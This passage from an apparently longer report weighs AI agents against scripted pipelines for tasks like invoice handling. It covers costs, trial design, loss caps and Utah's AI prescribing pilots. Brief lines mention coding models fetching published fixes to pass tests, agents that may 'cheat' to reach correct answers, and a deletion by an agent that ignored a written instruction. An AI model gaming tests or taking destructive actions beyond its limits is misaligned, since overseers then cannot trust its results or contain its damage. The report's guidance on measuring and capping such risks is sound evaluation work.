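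Three engineers each working 2,000 hours a year at $60 an hour would cost $360,000. The agents cost $165,000, and 11 eight-hour days of one engineer's time would add about $5,000, so the saving would be about $190,000. If Sumner's estimate of the manual work were double the true amount, the saving would fall to about $10,000. Engineers with these skills often earn more than $60 an hour, which would increase the saving, but the repairs after 14 May would reduce it.

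Sumner doubts that this is the right comparison, because the team would never have spent a year on the rewrite and would realistically have kept fixing memory errors one by one. On that view, the agents are worth the value of a better Bun minus the cost of getting it. The new version fixes 128 bugs and is 2% to 5% faster in the published tests. In a test that built the same project 2,000 times, memory use fell from 6,745 to 609 megabytes. Some of these gains came from further work on the new code, and Sumner doesn't put a dollar value on any of them.

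Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, notes that headlines credited GitHub's migration to one engineer and $120,000 in tokens. That sum leaves out the engineer's 14.5 weeks of work, which would cost about $35,000 at $60 an hour, and the time colleagues spent reviewing the changes. Downie (2026), in *Making the migration affordable*, quotes Toub as saying that the rest of the team kept expanding the software throughout. Avoiding a long freeze on new features may have been worth more than the labour saved.

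For Bun, the fixed alternative would have been a program that translated each Zig pattern into its Rust equivalent by rule. Sumner wanted the result to look as if such a program had produced it. A model could have helped write the translator, leaving agents to handle only the code the translator couldn't convert. That might have been cheaper, or it might have failed in the many places where Zig leaves memory management to the programmer and Rust requires explicit rules. Nobody appears to have tried it, so the saving from using agents throughout is unknown.

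Both reports also come from companies with a commercial interest in good results, since Anthropic makes Claude and owns Bun, and GitHub sells Copilot. A company that spent $165,000 on an agent rewrite that never worked would be less likely to publish a long account of it. The two projects show that agents can do very large translations under good conditions, but not how often such attempts succeed.

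### Company profits

Surveys of whole companies cover more than a few impressive projects. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit, a share that had not risen. This result helps balance the coding reports, because a tool can be very good at some jobs without making much difference to a company's profit.

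It is also a blunt measure of whether a particular agent was worth using. In the worked example, giving an agent the pipeline's leftover cases was worth $10,825 a month, or about $130,000 a year. That is about 0.25% of a $50 million annual operating profit, so an executive could honestly report no effect on profit even though the agent was a good investment. The 37% includes companies with very small effects, and it relies on what respondents believed AI had done, which is hard to separate from the effects of changes in sales, wages and prices.

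The survey question covers AI of every kind, including chatbots, LLM workflows and older prediction software. One company's whole gain might come from a model that reads invoices inside a fixed pipeline, while another might have lost money on an agent but gained more from other AI. If the share of companies reporting an effect rose, the survey couldn't show whether letting models choose the steps caused the increase.

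## How an organisation can measure the trade-off for one task

Published tests can narrow the choice between an agent and a fixed pipeline, but few resemble a particular office's work. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) matched tasks from 43 agent benchmarks to US occupations. The tasks cluster in computing and mathematics, which employ 7.6% of workers. Management makes up 1.4% of the examples and legal work 0.3%. An accounts department therefore needs its own trial against a baseline. Most practitioners in Pan and colleagues' survey had not run one.

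### Choosing the cases

The trial should use real past cases, drawn at random from a full year so that they include the year-end rush and suppliers who bill only once. A random sample will contain few rare cases. If 1% of invoices arrive with new bank details, 300 random invoices will include about three. The office can add 60 more invoices with new bank details and give each invoice of this type less weight, so that together they still count for 1% of the average.

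Easy and hard cases need separate totals. In the worked example, the agent was worth using on the pipeline's leftover cases if it got more than about 88% of them right. Suppose it gets 93% right in the trial. With 100 leftover cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from 86% to 97%, so the agent's true accuracy could still be below the threshold. With 300, the interval runs from 89.5% to 95.4%, which is entirely above it.

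The developers can use some of the cases while they build, but they shouldn't see the rest until both systems are finished. Scores on cases they used for tuning will probably be too high, as they were for Kumar and colleagues' machine-written workflows.

### Building two fair competitors

The office should first build the best pipeline it can maintain, which now includes asking a model to write the workflow. It should then give the agent the same number of staff hours, the same model, the same permissions and the same written procedure as the pipeline. If the pipeline's author spent two weeks learning how the office handles part-payments, the agent's instructions should include what the author learned.

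The system built second benefits from the mistakes made on the first. Two developers working in parallel would avoid this, but a small office may have only one. It can at least log the hours and give the pipeline a final day of repairs after the agent is finished. Someone should also read a few dozen of the agent's runs before the test to look for rejected tool calls and cut-off replies, since these are faults in the harness that a developer can fix.

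### Running both without letting either act

Both systems then process the sealed cases on a copy of the office's records. Every tool that pays, sends or edits has a stand-in that records the request and returns a normal reply, so the system carries on as if it had acted. The copy has to end at the moment the case arrived. Otherwise the agent may find the clerk's note on the outcome, as coding models fetched published fixes from GitHub.

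This method works poorly for tasks that depend on other people's answers, such as a reply from a supplier, because the agent's messages are never sent. The reviewers can judge the messages, but testing the later steps requires a small live trial in which a person approves every action.

Software should put each proposed action into the same format and remove anything that reveals which system it came from. A reviewer then sees the two versions in random order. Adding the clerk's original decision as a third version takes little extra work and lets the office measure people's error rate, which the net-gain formula treats as zero.

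Reviewers can concentrate on the cases where the agent and the pipeline disagree. They can also check a sample of the cases where the two agree, since systems built on the same model may make the same mistake. Suppose the two disagree on 60 of 500 cases, and reviewers prefer the agent's answer in 38 and the pipeline's in 22. If the systems were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 5% of the time, so it is borderline evidence that the agent is better. Reviewers should also check how the agent reached some of its correct answers, in case it cheated.

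Running the agent five times on 50 of the cases would show how much its results vary. The trial and the office's existing records then supply the terms of the formula:

| Term | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|
| Cases per month (N) | The intake log |
| Coverage (c) | Share of trial cases the system finishes without passing them to a person |
| Share correct (q) | The blind review, with rare cases reweighted |
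| Value of a correct case (v) | The fee, or the cost of leaving the case undone |
| Loss from an error (L) | Past refunds, late fees and hours spent on corrections |
| Run cost (k) | Token logs at current prices, including failed runs |
| Review cost (r) | Timed reviews, multiplied by the share of cases reviewed |
| Chance of a successful attack (a) | Share of planted attacks that succeed, multiplied by how often the mail filter finds real attempts |
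| Damage from an attack (D) | The largest action the permissions allow |
| Cost of handling by hand (h) | Timesheets, kept separately for easy and hard cases |
| Upkeep (U) | Repair tickets, plus the building cost spread over the system's expected life |

The estimates of a and D will be the least reliable. A mail filter counts only the attempts it detects, and the quality of planted attacks depends on the skill of the person who writes them.

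### Testing several levels of freedom

A trial with one agent and one pipeline covers only two of the possible designs. Kang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, suggest that researchers report results along a ladder: open instruction, broad prompt, skill list, executable skill card and scripted pipeline. Applied to the invoice task, the ladder might look like this:

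| Rung | What the system receives | Who chooses the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Open instruction | "Settle this invoice correctly", and the tools | The model |
| Broad prompt | The goal, the company's policies and a description of common problems | The model |
| Skill list | The names of methods that have worked, such as searching for a supplier's former name | The model |
| Executable skill card | Each method as tested code, with notes on when to use it | The model chooses the method, and the code sets the steps within it |
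| Scripted pipeline | A program that applies the methods in a set order | The program's author |

The first three rungs differ mainly in how much information the model gets, while the last two also take decisions away from it. If results improve from the first rung to the third and then level off, the agent needed information and gains nothing from a fixed order. If results jump at the last rung, enforcing the order itself improves them.

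Kang and colleagues did not test this exact ladder. They gave a coding agent a pool of 665,000 training examples and asked it to choose at most 10,000 that would best train a model to answer questions about pictures. Each session allowed ten attempts, and the agent saw its test scores after each one. The researchers varied the guidance and recorded each session's best score:

| Guidance | Average best score | Range |
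|---|---|---|
| Open prompt | 33.7 | 32.5–34.0 |
| Optional list of strategies | 33.8 | 33.7–34.0 |
| Optional summaries of research papers | 33.6 | 33.4–33.7 |
| Required to cite evidence for every change | 32.9 | 32.5–33.3 |
| Required to adapt a published method | 34.0 | 32.6–34.9 |

One of the two strict procedures had the worst average score and the other had the best, so adding structure did not steadily raise or lower the score. The procedure with the best average also had the widest range of scores, so an office that ran each rung once could easily choose the wrong rung.

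LESS, a published selection method with fixed steps, averaged 33.6, close to most of the agent's results. But the agent's scores are the best of ten attempts on the same tests, and picking the best attempt can raise a score through luck alone. Random selection averaged 31.9, while the best of ten random selections scored 32.5, a gain of 0.6 points. The agent's strongest condition beat LESS by only 0.4 points. In an office trial, the sealed cases prevent this problem if the developers look at the results only once.

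Testing all five rungs on every case would be expensive. An office can try all five on its development cases, then test only the pipeline and the best one or two agents on the sealed cases.

### How hard a task the agent can handle

An average over all cases also doesn't show the point at which the agent starts to fail. Wang and colleagues define an agent's autonomy level as the highest task complexity at which its success rate meets a chosen threshold. They measure complexity by the number of workflow steps, where a step is a meaningful unit such as "find the contract" rather than a single click. Their definition measures what an agent can do without help, which differs from both this report's definition of autonomy and Kolluri and colleagues' count of actions that need no approval.

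Suppose the office tests 200 invoices at each of four levels:

| Steps needed | Correct, of 200 | Success rate | Lower end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 194 | 97% | 93.6% |
| 4 | 188 | 94% | 89.8% |
| 6 | 180 | 90% | 85.1% |
| 8 | 162 | 81% | 75.0% |

The agent's autonomy level is eight steps with a threshold of 80%, the figure in Wang and colleagues' example, and six steps with a threshold of 88%. Wang and colleagues also ask for statistical confidence. If the lower end of the confidence interval has to meet the threshold, the levels fall to six and four steps.

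The threshold should depend on what the alternative costs. The 88% figure assumed that a person handles each leftover case for $8. If an eight-step invoice takes a clerk twice as long and costs $16, the agent is the better choice if it gets more than about 72% right, before counting upkeep. An agent that gets 81% right would therefore be worth using on these invoices, even though it falls short of 88%. Hard cases often cost more to review as well, which would raise the required rate again.

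Counting steps is an imperfect measure of difficulty. When Wang and colleagues had a language model compare tasks at neighbouring levels, it rated the one with more steps as more complex in 82.6% of comparisons. The count also doesn't reflect how much the steps depend on one another. Wang and colleagues recommend splitting tasks above the threshold level into simpler parts and giving those to the agent. If the same split works every time, the office can use it as the outline of a pipeline.

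### What a clean trial cannot rule out

A trial of a few hundred cases can measure ordinary accuracy, but it reveals very little about rare, serious failures. If each run independently has a probability p of failing badly, the chance of seeing no such failure in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p reaches about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

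After 300 runs without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. The worked example assumed one successful attack per 100,000 cases. Confirming a rate that low would take 300,000 runs without a successful attack, or ten years at 2,500 leftover cases a month. If one failure occurs in n runs, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

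Even these figures are optimistic. Running the same 300 invoices 100 times doesn't count as 30,000 independent runs, since agents tend to fail repeatedly on the same cases. A trial without attackers gives no upper bound on how often attacks would succeed. Few offices will keep the same model for ten years, and they would have to restart the count with each new one.

### Capping the loss

Since the office can't prove that disasters are rare enough, it has to limit their size. How much the agent can lose on a case depends on its permissions, its spending limits and how easily someone can undo its actions. Safin and Balta describe two ways to limit this loss. In tool fencing, the tool itself checks every request and rejects any outside the permitted range. In write staging, the agent's action goes into a draft or pending record, and the real record changes only after a separate step. For example,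 a payment might wait in a queue until the next morning so that a clerk can cancel it.

A written instruction to the model is not a cap, as the PocketOS deletion showed.

The worked example shows how much a cap can change the decision. Suppose the agent handles the pipeline's leftovers and had no disasters in 1,000 trial runs. By the rule of three, as many as three cases in 1,000 could still go badly wrong. Now suppose the payment tool refuses anything above $1,000 and sends it to a clerk, so that clerks handle 10% of the leftovers instead of the agent. The gains below are relative to using only the pipeline and people.

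| | No cap | $1,000 cap |
|---|---|---|
| Largest loss from one case | $50,000 | $1,000 |
| Cases the agent handles per month | 2,500 | 2,250 |
| Monthly gain if one case in 100,000 goes badly wrong | $10,825 | $10,745 |
| Monthly gain if three in 1,000 do | −$362,925 | $4,018 |

If the office's guess about the risk was right, the cap costs it $80 a month. If the risk is as high as the trial results allow, the cap turns a ruinous loss into a modest gain. With the cap, 1,000 clean runs are enough to justify going ahead, as long as they resemble future cases, whereas going ahead without it would mean relying on the guess. The office needs to estimate the risk of attacks separately, but the cap limits their damage too.

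Besides a limit on each payment, the office needs a limit per supplier and a limit on the daily total, both enforced by software outside the model. With only a per-payment limit, an agent could split a $15,000 payment into 15 parts, or make the same mistake on hundreds of invoices before anyone noticed.

Caps can also make some human approvals unnecessary. Safin and Balta describe a public body whose system sorts incoming documents, summarises them and emails them to the right department. The designers first considered having an expert approve every email, but as the sorting became more accurate, they dropped this check and sent only low-confidence items to an expert. The system could not change case records beyond what the task required, and staff who received a misdirected email could forward it. The designers judged that a draft stage would have been justified if the system had written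 directly to an official record.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

A trial without real actions leaves some questions open, so an organisation may want to loosen supervision in stages once the system goes live. In October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health can issue first prescriptions for acne. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the AI can prescribe only topical treatments from a short list. This limits the harm a mistake can do, since a wrong acne cream will usually do less harm than a wrong heart drug.

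ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's account of three stages of physician review. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it. For the next 400, the AI prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or an escalation.

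The pilot changes how much approval the AI needs, but it may not change how much autonomy the AI has. Patients complete a questionnaire, scan their face from five angles and receive a treatment plan. The system behind these steps could easily be a fixed pipeline, but the staging would work the same way for an agent.

The table applies the rule of three to each stage. For the last stage, we assume 1,000 prescriptions a month.

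| Stage | Cases reviewed | When | Error rate still possible if reviewers find none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients 1–100 | 100 | Before the patient receives the prescription | 3% |
| Patients 101–500 | 400 | Afterwards | 0.75% |
| First two stages together | 500 | – | 0.6% |
| Monthly sample | 100 a month | Afterwards | 3% from one month, 0.33% from nine |

The first two stages could therefore miss an error that affects one patient in 200. The monthly sample is better at detecting a general decline than a single bad prescription, which has a 90% chance of falling outside the sample. The review of side effects will catch some of the remaining errors, but only after a patient has noticed the harm.

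To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. If the state measures agreement on only the first 100 patients, an AI with a true agreement rate of 90% has about a 6% chance of passing, and one with a true rate of 95% has about a 38% chance of failing. The agreement target is a reasonable screen for ordinary mistakes. The requirement of no serious adverse events is a much weaker screen, because an AI that seriously harmed one patient in 500 on average would have about a 37% chance of seriously harming none of the first 500.

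Agreement also depends on who is judging. In an earlier Utah pilot, an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of its renewal decisions, and that agreement rose to 97% after a second physician's review. The second review therefore eliminated two-thirds of the apparent errors. Under a 95% target, the same system would fail with one reviewer and pass with two. Physicians also considered only 69% of its referrals to doctors appropriate, so nearly a third may have taken up a doctor's time unnecessarily.

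The renewal pilot covers 192 drugs for conditions such as diabetes and depression. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians review the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. If they found no errors among these 1,250 patients' renewals, the upper bound on the error rate would be 0.24%, compared with 0.6% for acne. A larger sample makes sense where an error can do more harm.

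An office can limit losses by reviewing actions before they are taken, but reviewing them afterwards mainly measures the losses. Utah's draft law on clinical AI, from November 2026, makes a similar distinction. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), the draft counts a review as meaningful only if a licensed provider evaluates the specific output before it reaches the patient. An office should therefore have its caps in place before it switches from reviewing actions beforehand to reviewing them afterwards.

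### A decision rule

The office should apply the rule to each group of cases separately, using the lower end of the interval for the agent's accuracy and the upper bound on the rate of rare failures.

- **Keep the script** for any group in which the pipeline is worth more per case than the agent. In the worked example, this covers all 7,000 routine cases, where even a perfect agent would earn 64 cents less per case.
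- **Send only the exceptions to the agent** if the pipeline reliably flags the cases it can't handle, the agent is worth more on them than a person, and the total gain exceeds the agent's upkeep after the caps are in place. If any of these conditions fails, people should keep the exceptions.
- **Let the agent run the whole task** if its shortfall on routine cases costs less than the pipeline's upkeep. In the worked example, the shortfall would have to be below about 43 cents a case.

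The third condition is easiest to meet when there are few cases. A pipeline that costs $10,000 to build and lasts two years costs about $417 a month before repairs. With 100 cases a month, the pipeline has to be worth $4.17 more per case than the agent to recover that money. Giving the agent the whole task may also make sense if the pipeline often makes mistakes without flagging them, because the office then can't tell which cases to send on.

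If the evidence does not clearly favour one of two options, the office can start with the one that is easier to reverse. That usually means sending a small share of exceptions to the agent and keeping the pipeline running.

### When to test again

A trial result applies to one combination of model, harness, tools, permissions and kind of case, so the office should test again when any of these changes. Nolla Health can't change its safety protocol on its own during its Utah pilot, because the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires written approval signed by all parties for amendments to the proposal. An office could require similar approval for a change of model, which a provider may otherwise make on its own schedule.

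The second test is much cheaper than the first. Rerunning the agent on 500 sealed cases costs $95 at the worked example's prices, and reviewers mainly need to check the answers that changed. Each round should replace some of the old cases with recent ones, because developers gradually learn what the sealed set contains. A new model that scores as well as the old one can still fail in different places, so the organisation should start it under the tighter caps and return to fuller review for a while.

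When a supplier redesigns its portal, the office should test both systems on the new pages and redo the break-even calculation with the actual cost of the repairs.

Some changes, such as a new kind of supplier or an unannounced model update, come without warning. A monthly sample can catch the larger ones. Suppose the agent is normally 96% correct and a clerk checks 100 of its cases each month. If the office investigates whenever the clerk finds eight or more errors, it will have a false alarm about once every 21 months. If accuracy falls to 90%, the office has a 79% chance of noticing in the first month.
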